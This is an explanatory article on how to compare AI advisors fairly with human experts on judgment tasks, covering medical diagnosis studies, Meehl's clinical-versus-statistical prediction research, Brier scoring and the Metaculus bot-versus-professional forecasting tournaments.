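# How to compare AI advisors fairly with human experts on judgment tasks

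## What it means to compare AI advice with expert advice

Comparisons between artificial intelligence and human experts measure how well each performs judgment tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, estimating the chance of a recession or ruling on a legal question. Researchers have compared experts with mechanical methods since the 1920s, when the method was a tally of facts on paper. Today they usually test a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, and the results often favour the model. Critics often object that one side had more time, more information or an easier version of the task. Whether they are right depends partly on the purpose of the comparison.

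Revell (2026) reports in the Fox Business article *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's diagnosis tool was "more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases". The tool is an orchestrator, software that simulates a panel of clinicians, so the result applies to that whole system and may not hold for the chatbot on a doctor's phone. It is unclear from the quoted claim how many doctors were tested, how experienced they were, and whether they could use reference works, colleagues or a search engine. The "complex" cases may be ones that a general physician would normally pass to a specialist. "Accurate" could mean naming the exact disease first or including it somewhere in a list.

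The ratio is also less reliable than it looks. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) cited Microsoft's earlier figures of 85.5 percent for the tool and 20 percent for experienced physicians, a ratio above four. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) put the tool's score at 83 percent. If "more than twice" means only slightly more than twice, the tool's score hardly changed between the two versions and the doctors' score roughly doubled.

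A judgment task requires an expert to reach a conclusion, such as a probability, a diagnosis, a legal ruling or a choice of strategy, under uncertainty. An AI advisor is an AI system, including its model, tools and surrounding software, whose output is meant to inform a person's decision. The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the task, to which the AI's score is compared. The comparator is the person or group who supplied that baseline.

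The same AI results can support the headline "AI matches doctors" or "AI falls well short of doctors", depending on which doctors the AI is compared with. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, a review of medical prompting, cites a meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues that pooled 83 studies of diagnosis by AI models older than today's. The models averaged 52.1 percent accuracy. Their accuracy differed from that of non-expert physicians by 0.6 percentage points, which is well within chance, but was 15.8 points lower than that of expert physicians.

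### Three questions and what fairness means for each

People who ask whether an AI is better than an expert may have any of three questions in mind.

One kind of comparison measures ability. To be fair, it must give the AI and the experts the same case file, tools and time, then check which side reaches better conclusions. If the AI can search the web and the doctors cannot, the result mixes the AI's skill with the value of a search engine, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. The same problem arises if the doctors can examine a scan and the AI gets only a sentence describing it.

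A hospital manager deciding what to buy instead wants to know which side does better under real working conditions. A fair test for this purpose gives each side its usual conditions, even if they are very unequal. Suppose a patient's record runs to 400 pages, the AI can read all of it in a minute, and a doctor has ten minutes for the whole appointment. Holding the doctor to ten minutes makes the test an unfair measure of ability but a fair measure of what would happen in that clinic, because the shortage of time is part of what the manager wants to know about. The doctor should also be free to question the patient and phone a colleague, and the AI should receive the messy record that the hospital's software would really pass to it.

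The third question is whether people decide better with the AI's advice. To answer it, researchers need to score the decisions of the people who receive the advice, because they may ignore it, misread it or follow it when it is wrong. A fair comparison uses similar people facing similar cases, preferably assigned at random to get advice from the AI, from a human expert or from neither. If the keenest doctors choose the AI for themselves, their good results may be due more to the doctors than to the advice.

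Answering the first question does not answer the third, as an invented example shows. A doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 60 of them, only the AI is right about 20, only the doctor is right about 10, and both are wrong about the remaining 10. The AI therefore scores 80 and the doctor 70. Now the doctor sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision. A doctor who always defers to the AI scores 80, one who tosses a coin at each disagreement scores about 75, which is worse than the AI alone, and one who always recognises the better answer scores 90. To beat the AI, the doctor has to choose correctly in more than 20 of the 30 cases where exactly one of them is right. The two separate scores don't measure whether doctors can do that.

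A dispute in August 2026 concerned this step from ability to advice. An essay in the medical journal JAMA by the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predicted that autonomous AI would be ready for some medical work by 2030. In the passage that Medical Economics quoted, the essay argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, the data suggest that it also beats the two together, so a human who steps in to correct the AI is likely to make things worse. In the example, this means predicting that doctors will choose correctly in too few of the 30 disputed cases to improve on the AI alone. The prediction may be right, but only a test with recipients of the advice can settle it. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied by asking whether anyone with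 chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room. That is a reasonable question about working conditions, but it doesn't address the essay's evidence about accuracy.

Critics can also mix up the questions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* criticizes studies in leading journals for giving doctors written case summaries, which it says made them compete on the AI's "home turf", and calls the studies' conclusions "scientifically invalid". The objection is strong against the claim that an AI would outperform doctors in a clinic, since much of a doctor's work is finding out what belongs in the summary. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the AI reasons better from a written summary, because both sides read the same text. In many such cases, the problem is that the conclusion is broader than what was tested.

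According to the editorial *Publishing in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, medical journal editors increasingly look for studies that compare the clinician alone, the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. Such a study can address both ability and advice, but it applies to real working conditions only if the setting resembles a real workplace.

### The Brier score

Diagnoses can be scored by the percentage that are correct, since each one is usually right or wrong. Forecasters give probabilities, which are usually scored with the Brier score. This is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1.

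Suppose two forecasters each answer two questions, and the first event happens but the second does not. Forecaster A gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.065. Forecaster B gives 0.6 and 0.4, so both squared errors are 0.16 and the average is 0.16. A count of correct calls would rank them equal, because both leaned the right way on both questions. A gets the better (lower) Brier score for being more confident in the right direction. Confidence in the wrong direction raises the score sharply. A forecaster who said 0.9 both times would have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful reference point. Some publications add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so two published scores are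 comparable only if they use the same version.

The score depends on the questions as well as on the forecaster. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The first term measures the forecaster's error. It is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. The second term measures the uncertainty in the event itself, which skill can't reduce. A perfect forecaster therefore still expects a score of 0.25 on questions where the true probability is 0.5. On questions where it is 0.95, a poor forecaster who says 0.75 expects 0.04 + 0.0475, or about 0.09. The poor forecaster gets a much better score only because the questions are easier. An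 AI's Brier score on one set of questions therefore can't be fairly compared with experts' scores on another.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists met most of these problems decades before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over. In the statistical method, a formula or table combines them, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate, according to the passages collected in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

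Meehl acknowledged the limits of this evidence. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness. Some tested formulas on the same people whose data had been used to set the weights, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Too little was known about the experts, and Meehl saw no reason to treat the guesses of one "otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician" as a fair sample of clinical judgment.

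Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, summarised a meta-analysis that Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. It covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 comparisons between mechanical prediction and clinicians' judgment. A study counted for one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinicians. Those 8 studies had no obvious feature in common.

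The two sides often worked from different data. In a study of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota, published in 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared counselors' predictions of college grades with those of a formula that used only high-school rank and an aptitude test score. The counselors had both numbers, plus further test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The two methods did almost equally well for women, but for men the counselors' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.35 and the formula's at 0.45. Meehl's book treats that gap as statistically insignificant, while the 1996 article calls it significant, so the safest reading is that the extra information gave the counselors no visible advantage.

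Grove and Meehl included a study if either the clinicians or the formula had all the data the other had, and perhaps more. They excluded studies in which each had data the other lacked. In most of the included studies the clinicians had more data, and in none did the formula have more. They argued that a bias in a known direction undermines a result only if the favoured side wins, so extra data cannot explain why clinicians who had it lost or tied.

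This rule also applies to AI. Beating experts who had better tools is stronger evidence of an AI's ability than beating them on equal terms, and a win shows much less if the AI had the better tools. When each side has a different advantage, such as more time for the experts and web search for the AI, the direction of the bias is unknown and the rule doesn't help.

Grove and Meehl also excluded studies that tested the two methods on different people, and some in which the clinicians could decline to judge the hard cases. The sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 parole study shows how much abstaining can matter. In Meehl's account, when two prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, against 76 percent for a count of 21 facts about each prisoner. But the psychiatrists had set aside an unknown number of prisoners as doubtful, while the count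 covered everyone. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the count.

Melton ran an early test of advice in which 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 first-year students. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do slightly worse than the formula alone, although the difference was of borderline significance. But when they could use the statistical table, the weaker counselors predicted as well as the good ones. Advice can therefore improve people's predictions while still leaving them less accurate than the advice itself, which bears directly on the JAMA essay's claim.

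The parallel with the old formulas is limited because they combined facts that people had already gathered and often interpreted, including psychiatrists' own ratings of their patients. Their success showed that people combine information poorly, but not who is better at collecting it. An AI that reads a doctor's case summary is likewise working with information that a person has already collected.

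### How good published human baselines are

Machine learning researchers were slower to take up the human side of these comparisons. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They drew on measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation to recommend how researchers should design, carry out and report a human baseline, then condensed the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to each of the 115. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI reliably.

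The plain-language summary of *Position* identifies two common faults in these comparisons: too few human participants, and different tasks for the humans and the AI systems. To see why the number of participants matters, suppose experts in some field vary in accuracy with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An average over 5 of them has a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 points, while an average over 50 has a margin of about 3. A study with 5 experts can therefore easily show a ten-point lead for the AI that would disappear with a different 5. Adding participants doesn't fix the second fault. If the experts write out a diagnosis and the AI picks one from a list, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of a difference that is partly due to the tasks.

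*HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, 47 of them as a number. Only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test, and only one stated their screen resolution. Answering questions about images is mostly simpler than expert judgment, so these figures may not apply to medicine or law. When a report omits the time limit, readers cannot tell whether the test was fair.

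Reporting standards are meant to close that gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also report what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

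In medicine, *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024) is meant to help authors, journal editors and peer reviewers, and to supplement existing reporting guidelines for machine learning in healthcare. Drogt, Milota and colleagues wrote in it that claims of AI outperforming doctors often lack specificity, context and empirical grounding. To be specific, the Microsoft headline would have to name the system and the kind of doctor. To give context, it would have to say that the cases were simulated and unusually hard. To be empirically grounded, it would have to claim only a higher score on those cases under those conditions, since better care for patients has still to be shown.

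## Choosing the human experts, singly or as a group

Researchers have to decide which field and level of expertise to recruit, whether to report the average expert's performance or the best expert's, and whether the experts answer alone or as a group. They also have to choose the AI system, and a poor choice of system can distort the result as much as a poor choice of experts.

### Field and level of expertise

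Anriot, Yan, Coste and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, compared three AI systems with 652 physicians on the diagnosis of skin lesions. Each case included the patient's details, the history of the lesion, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image, which is a magnified view of the skin. The main measure was accuracy across nine diagnostic categories. These are the results as reported in The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*:

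| Who or what made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient data added | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| An older image classifier | 56.7% |

PanDerm is a large model trained on images of skin. Its image-only version scored 6.3 points higher than the average physician and matched physicians with three to ten years of experience. It scored 2.0 points lower than the most experienced group, a statistically significant difference.

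PanDerm's win over the average physician is the least informative of these results, because the average depends on who took the test. The physicians in this study had a median age of 33. Suppose another study recruits only beginners who score 59.1 percent and experts who score 74.2 percent. If half are experts, the average is 66.7 percent and PanDerm wins easily. If nine in ten are experts, the average is 72.7 percent and PanDerm narrowly loses, even though the AI and the individual doctors perform no differently.

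Luc Thomas, the senior author, said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that most earlier contests were "kind of unfair to human beings" because they did not resemble a real consultation. His team used a test it had developed years earlier for students, which included rare tumours as well as melanomas and moles. Including rare tumours probably favours the most experienced doctors, since a beginner may never have seen one. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, noted that the readers were mostly French, and Thomas described them as people interested in diagnosing skin cancer. They completed the test 1,092 times, so some took it more than once. It is unclear how well they represent the doctors patients would see elsewhere.

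The ranking also changed with the task. When the task was only to classify lesions as benign or malignant, image-only PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians. Balanced accuracy is normally the average of sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions caught) and specificity (the share of benign lesions correctly cleared). PanDerm's specificity was 94 percent and the physicians' was 65 percent. If the usual formula applies, PanDerm caught about 70 percent of malignant lesions and the physicians about 65 percent. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) instead attributes higher sensitivity to physicians in general, a claim that is secure only for the most experienced readers.

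A title such as "dermatologist" can cover very different levels of skill. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence*, published in 2026, tested 17 dermatologists and four general chatbots on nail disorders. Residents, who are still in training, correctly diagnosed 58.3 percent of cases, board-certified dermatologists 70.8 percent and nail specialists 85.0 percent. The chatbots averaged 25.0 percent, and the best of them, Gemini, reached 35.0 percent. All three human groups did better than the chatbots in this study, but the size of their lead varied widely by group.

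Results from a small group of top specialists are hard to generalize to others in their field. The nail specialists' 95 percent interval, 76.7 to 90.7 percent, is what a standard formula gives for 85 correct answers out of 100 independent ones, but only five people gave those answers. The interval describes how well these five do on such cases and understates the uncertainty about nail specialists in general.

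Years of experience and job titles are easy to record but are only rough guides to skill. Forecasting offers a better measure, because every forecast can eventually be checked against an outcome. Superforecasters are people selected for their record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Comparable records seldom exist in medicine, law or business strategy, so researchers in those fields usually have to rely on credentials and should report them in detail.

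### The average performer or the best one

An AI described as "better than the experts" may have beaten their average score or every expert's score. These are very different achievements, and the best score in a group is partly due to luck.

Suppose 100 bots and 10 people are equally skilled, and luck independently moves each one's final score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the top bot will finish about 7.5 points above its true level, and the top person about 4.6 points above theirs. A chart comparing the two would then show the AI about 3 points ahead, only because there were more bots and so more chances for a lucky score.

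Comparing the best AI with the average human biases the result toward the AI, and comparing the average AI with the best human does the reverse. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing both the people and the AI systems based on their results on one set of questions and scoring them on another, since luck on the first set doesn't carry over.

### Why a group is a harder opponent

A group's average forecast is usually more accurate than the forecast of a typical member, because some of the members' errors cancel out. For squared errors, the measure behind the Brier score, the gain is exact. If n people give forecasts f₁ to fₙ, their average is f̄ and the outcome is x (1 or 0), then

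(f̄ − x)² = average of (fᵢ − x)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their forecasts. Each member's error is (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − x), where fᵢ is the member's forecast, f̄ is the average forecast and x is the true value. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives the result, because deviations from an average add up to zero and so the cross term disappears.

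If three experts give probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.070. Their average forecast is 0.767, and the squared distances of the three forecasts from it average 0.016. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore 0.070 − 0.016 = 0.054, the same as squaring its error of 0.233 directly.

The spread can never be negative, so the average forecast is never worse than the average member. It can still be worse than the best member, and the person who said 0.9 scored 0.01, far better than the group. But nobody knows beforehand who the best member will be, and the best person on one question is often not the best on the next. Suppose two events both happen, and one forecaster gives them 0.9 and 0.5 while another gives 0.5 and 0.9. Each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.13. Their average forecast is 0.7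 both times, which scores 0.09, better than either of them.

Averaging forecasts doesn't reduce error if the forecasters always agree, however many there are. If the members' errors from the true probability are equally large on average, with no shared bias, and any two members' errors have a correlation of r, then the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is r + (1 − r)/n times a single member's. With five forecasters, that is 36 percent of a single member's error if the correlation is 0.2, and 84 percent if it is 0.8. Asking one model the same question five times is likely to be closer to the second case, since every answer comes from the same training.

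Many studies use the median instead of the average, but the median doesn't have that guarantee. In the example above, the median is 0.8. If the event happens, its squared error is 0.04, better than the average forecast's 0.054. If the event doesn't happen, its squared error is 0.64, worse than the three members' average squared error of 0.603. The median's advantage is that one extreme forecast barely changes it.

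It is therefore unfair to compare one model with the median of a group, or an ensemble of models with one person. In both cases, part of the gap comes from combining answers and would appear even if the people and the models were equally good. A fair comparison is between one person and one model, or between two groups, one of people and one of models. Grove and Meehl's rule about known biases applies to the unfair comparisons. A single model's win over a panel's median still counts, but a loss doesn't show whether the model would also lose to the panel's individual members.

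### The Metaculus tournament of spring 2026

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs contests that compare a group of bots, which are programs that submit forecasts automatically, with a group of human experts. Its spring 2026 tournament included 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus gave ten of its professional forecasters a random sample of each week's questions. It selects these professionals for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Both groups answered 99 of the scored questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, so they could not copy them.

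Metaculus formed the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions the Pros had not received and taking the top ten. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones.

This precaution made a difference, because four of the ten bots Metaculus picked were not among the ten best on the 99 shared questions. If Metaculus had waited for the results and then chosen the ten best, it would have replaced those four with bots that had done better, partly by luck, on the questions that counted.

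The head-to-head score for a question that resolves "yes" is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability).

A negative score means that the Pros gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the bots did. If the Pros gave it 0.80, the score is about −1.3 when the bots gave it 0.79 and −20 when they gave it 0.655. The identity for squared errors applies to these teams only by analogy, because the score is logarithmic and most of the team forecasts are medians. When probabilities are averaged, however, the logarithmic score of the average is never worse than the members' average score, as with squared errors.

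The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 it had averaged −20.03, and Metaculus found the Pros' lead highly significant. Wilson (2026) reported on December 1, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the latest round was even closer.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
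| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The questions differ from season to season, so small changes between rows mean little. The jump between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to dismiss for that reason, because the two intervals are far apart. The spring 2026 interval still allows for a modest lead by either side.

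Yet when Metaculus ranked the same Pros and bots individually on the 99 questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. That seems hard to reconcile with the teams being nearly level.

Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The bots' makers worked separately, so some of the bots' errors cancelled out. The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. Each Pro's own forecast therefore probably included much of what the group knew, leaving less to gain from taking the median. For the same reason, the ranking of individual Pros doesn't show how ten people would have done working alone.

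Some of the margins in the ranking were also small. The ninth Pro averaged 20.57 points per question and the best-placed bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.49. These points measure how much better an entrant did than the other participants on the same question. Metaculus ranked by total points, which rewards answering every question, and GreeneiBot2 had missed five. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had a higher average than six of the Pros but answered only 71 questions. With different questions or fewer missed ones, "nine of ten" could easily have been six or seven.

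The summer round supports this. Only four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine, although the team score moved by about one point, well within chance. The number of humans who beat every bot is memorable but unstable, and Metaculus treats the contest between teams as the more rigorous test.

The average can also mislead. In spring the Pros had the better score on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bot team's wins were by larger margins. Someone who wanted the better forecast on most questions would have chosen the Pros, while the two teams were about equal for someone who mainly wanted to avoid being badly wrong. The bot team did better than the Pros on numerical questions (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), so a different mix of questions could have changed the winner. There were only 27 numerical questions, too few to settle whether bots are better at them.

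### What team size did

Adding bots did not keep improving the team. In spring, the differences between teams of two to ten bots were within the noise. Beyond ten, the results got worse, levelling off at around 50 bots. Wilson reported that in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, against −0.26 for the top ten.

The averaging identity shows how this can happen. If a fourth forecaster who says 0.2 joins the earlier group of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the spread rises from 0.016 to 0.072, but the average squared error rises more, from 0.070 to 0.213. The group's squared error, which is the average squared error minus the spread, therefore rises from 0.054 to 0.141. A new member improves the group only if they raise the spread by more than they raise the average squared error.

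Researchers therefore need to fix the size and make-up of a group in advance, for people as well as for AI. A researcher who wanted to flatter an AI could compare it with the median of a large, unselective crowd, and the claim that it "beat the combined judgment of 200 people" would sound impressive. The skin-lesion study is a milder case, because its human consensus came from a pool of readers that included many beginners. On the benign-or-malignant question, PanDerm's area under the curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.91, against 0.78 for the consensus. A panel of only the most experienced dermatologists would be a harder test.

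### Choosing the AI entrant

A researcher who tests a popular chatbot with a simple prompt may underestimate what AI can do. Metaculus ran 65 bots that gave different models the same prompt of about 30 lines after a news search. The best of them came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 only one reached the top 20, finishing 18th out of 173. Other bot makers had become better at building the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it search, use tools, make several attempts or combine several models. A test of the plain model now misses more of what a good AI advisor can do than it did a year ago.

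The AI model's settings also affect its score. GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort averaged 11.32 points against the other in-house bots, while the standard version averaged 4.56. In all eight pairs that Metaculus tested, the version with more reasoning did better. An author who writes only that "GPT-5.1" lost to experts leaves out the reasoning setting, which is important information.

A strong scaffold also makes it harder to tell an individual from a group. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2 runs several research processes in parallel and combines the results of multiple runs. Nostreambot takes the median of several companies' models, and its maker includes Grok because Grok's forecasts have a low correlation with the others. The leaderboard counts each system as one entrant, though each is closer to a small committee. A buyer can reasonably treat such a system as one product, but a fair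 test of whether a *model* reasons better than a person compares either a single run with one person, or the whole system with a panel of people whose answers the researchers combine in a similar way.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, ranks people and bots together as individuals. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called this a "statistical dead heat" because luck plays such a large part in the contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August. De Neufville works with Preseen and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup at that point. In the spring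 tournament, it had qualified for the bot team and then finished outside the top ten bots on the shared questions. It may have improved since, or its luck may have changed, and fifty questions are too few to tell.

By November, Alexander (2026) wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cited the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence. For ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on an older superforecaster baseline, which raises problems of its own. Alexander's claim fits the 2026 results reasonably well when the best AI systems are compared with individual people. The team contests also support rough equality, but they have not shown a bot team beating a team of top forecasters.

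### Specialists, generalists or whoever would be consulted

Which experts to use depends on the claim. If a company says its AI diagnoses skin cancer at expert level, the comparison should use skin cancer specialists, preferably experienced ones. A comparison with generalists can't support that claim if they would normally refer the cases to someone else.

A clinic deciding whether to use the AI should instead compare it with whoever would otherwise give the advice. Thomas, whose study favoured the experts, still expects AI to be valuable where it is hard to see a doctor. In a town without a dermatologist, the alternative to PanDerm may be a family doctor or a long wait for an appointment. A two-point deficit against doctors with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience matters little there, because no such doctor is available. Similarly, Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters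 costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so for most decisions the realistic alternative is a manager's own guess.

Comparing an AI with generalists instead of specialists makes it easier for the AI to win, and critics have a point when they object. Beating an overworked generalist in one town would not show that a hospital could do without its specialists. The test also has to match the job generalists actually do. A family doctor who sees a strange mole needs to decide whether to refer the patient, not choose among nine diagnoses, and missing a cancer is much worse than making an unnecessary referral. A test that only counts exact diagnoses would understate how useful that doctor is. It could also overstate how useful an AI is, if the AI names common conditions well but misses too many cancers.

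Doctors at work may also perform differently from doctors taking a test. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review, describes an older skin-cancer algorithm that was more sensitive and more specific than 44 dermatologists in an experiment. When its developers compared it with 65 attending physicians in real practice, the physicians did better. The two comparisons involved different doctors as well as different settings, so it is hard to say which difference mattered more. But the physicians in practice are the ones patients would have consulted. Similarly, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu, Primiero and colleagues, 2025) reported that PanDerm outperformed clinicians at detecting early melanoma, but a year later the most experienced readers outperformed it on a broader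 range of lesions.

If the budget allows, a study should include several comparison groups and report each one separately, as Anriot and colleagues did with their experience groups. A patient in a large city can then look at the figure for experts, and a rural clinic at the figure for doctors like its own. Each group must be large enough to report separately, which is difficult in a field with few specialists. A study that can afford only one group should recruit the kind of people named in its claim.

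## Giving both sides the same information and tools

After choosing the experts and the AI system, researchers have to decide what information each may use. The case file is the information researchers provide for the test, such as a patient's history or the background to a forecasting question. Reference material is whatever a participant can look up during the test. Memory is what a participant already knows, which comes from education and practice for an expert and from training data for a model.

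Giving both sides the same tools does not give them the same information. In a closed-book test, neither side may look anything up, but a language model has already learned from a vast amount of published medicine and can recall much of what a doctor would need to check. This advantage is fair in a test of ability, since recall is part of ability, but the test does not reflect a doctor's working conditions, which include a computer for looking things up.

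The AI and the experts can also receive different case files. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared a diagnostic model called AMIE with 20 clinicians on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The clinicians saw the images and tables in each case, while AMIE received only the main text. AMIE's list of up to ten diagnoses still included the right one in 59.1 percent of cases, against 33.6 percent for clinicians working without any aids. By Grove and Meehl's rule, the missing images make AMIE's win more impressive, but the clinicians were also at a disadvantage because they had no reference works.

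### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis study

The best-known dispute over a closed-book test concerns Microsoft's diagnosis tool, MAI-DxO. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 consecutive cases, published in the same journal between 2017 and 2025, into interactive exercises. They did not run any version of the tool on the 56 newest cases until they had settled its design.

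Each exercise begins with two or three sentences about a patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and antimicrobial drugs have not relieved her symptoms. The participant can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case, including the answer, and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. It doesn't interpret results or respond to vague requests. If a participant orders a test that the published case never mentions, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, which hinted to participants that they were on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

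A second model, the judge, scores how closely the final diagnosis matches the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. A cost estimator adds up $300 for each visit and the price of every test, taken mostly from a large American health system's 2023 price list.

The human baseline came from 21 generalists in the United States and Britain, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked only on the 56 newest cases and made 764 diagnoses. They had no time limit and averaged 11.8 minutes per case.

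| Participant | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalists | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, a cheaper configuration | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who vetoes poor-value tests. The ensemble runs several such panels and picks the best answer. o3 alone reached 78.6 percent, while the most accurate doctor reached 41 percent, so most of the lead over the doctors came from the model, and the panel mainly saved money. The AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only cases from the newest 56. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so this difference doesn't inflate their lead.

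Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the cases are online and a search could turn up the answer. They also wanted to keep AI help out of the human baseline, since some search engines display summaries written by AI. Critics objected that doctors at work look up symptoms, consult medical databases and call specialists, and that a test without these is rigged. The researchers accept that the ban may not reflect real practice.

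The ban is defensible in a test of unaided ability, but much harder to defend when the result is used to make a claim about doctors in general. Microsoft AI told the public in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the tool's rate of correct diagnoses was "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". A reader would naturally assume those physicians were working as they normally do.

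The AMIE study gives some idea of how much the ban mattered. Two clinicians read each case, and each wrote a list of diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using search engines and standard medical resources, while the other used those and AMIE. Clinicians in the search group added the correct diagnosis in 37 of 302 cases and removed it in 12. This net gain of 25 cases raised the share of their lists containing the correct diagnosis by about 8 percentage points, to 44.5 percent. Searching closed roughly a third of the gap between unaided clinicians and AMIE.

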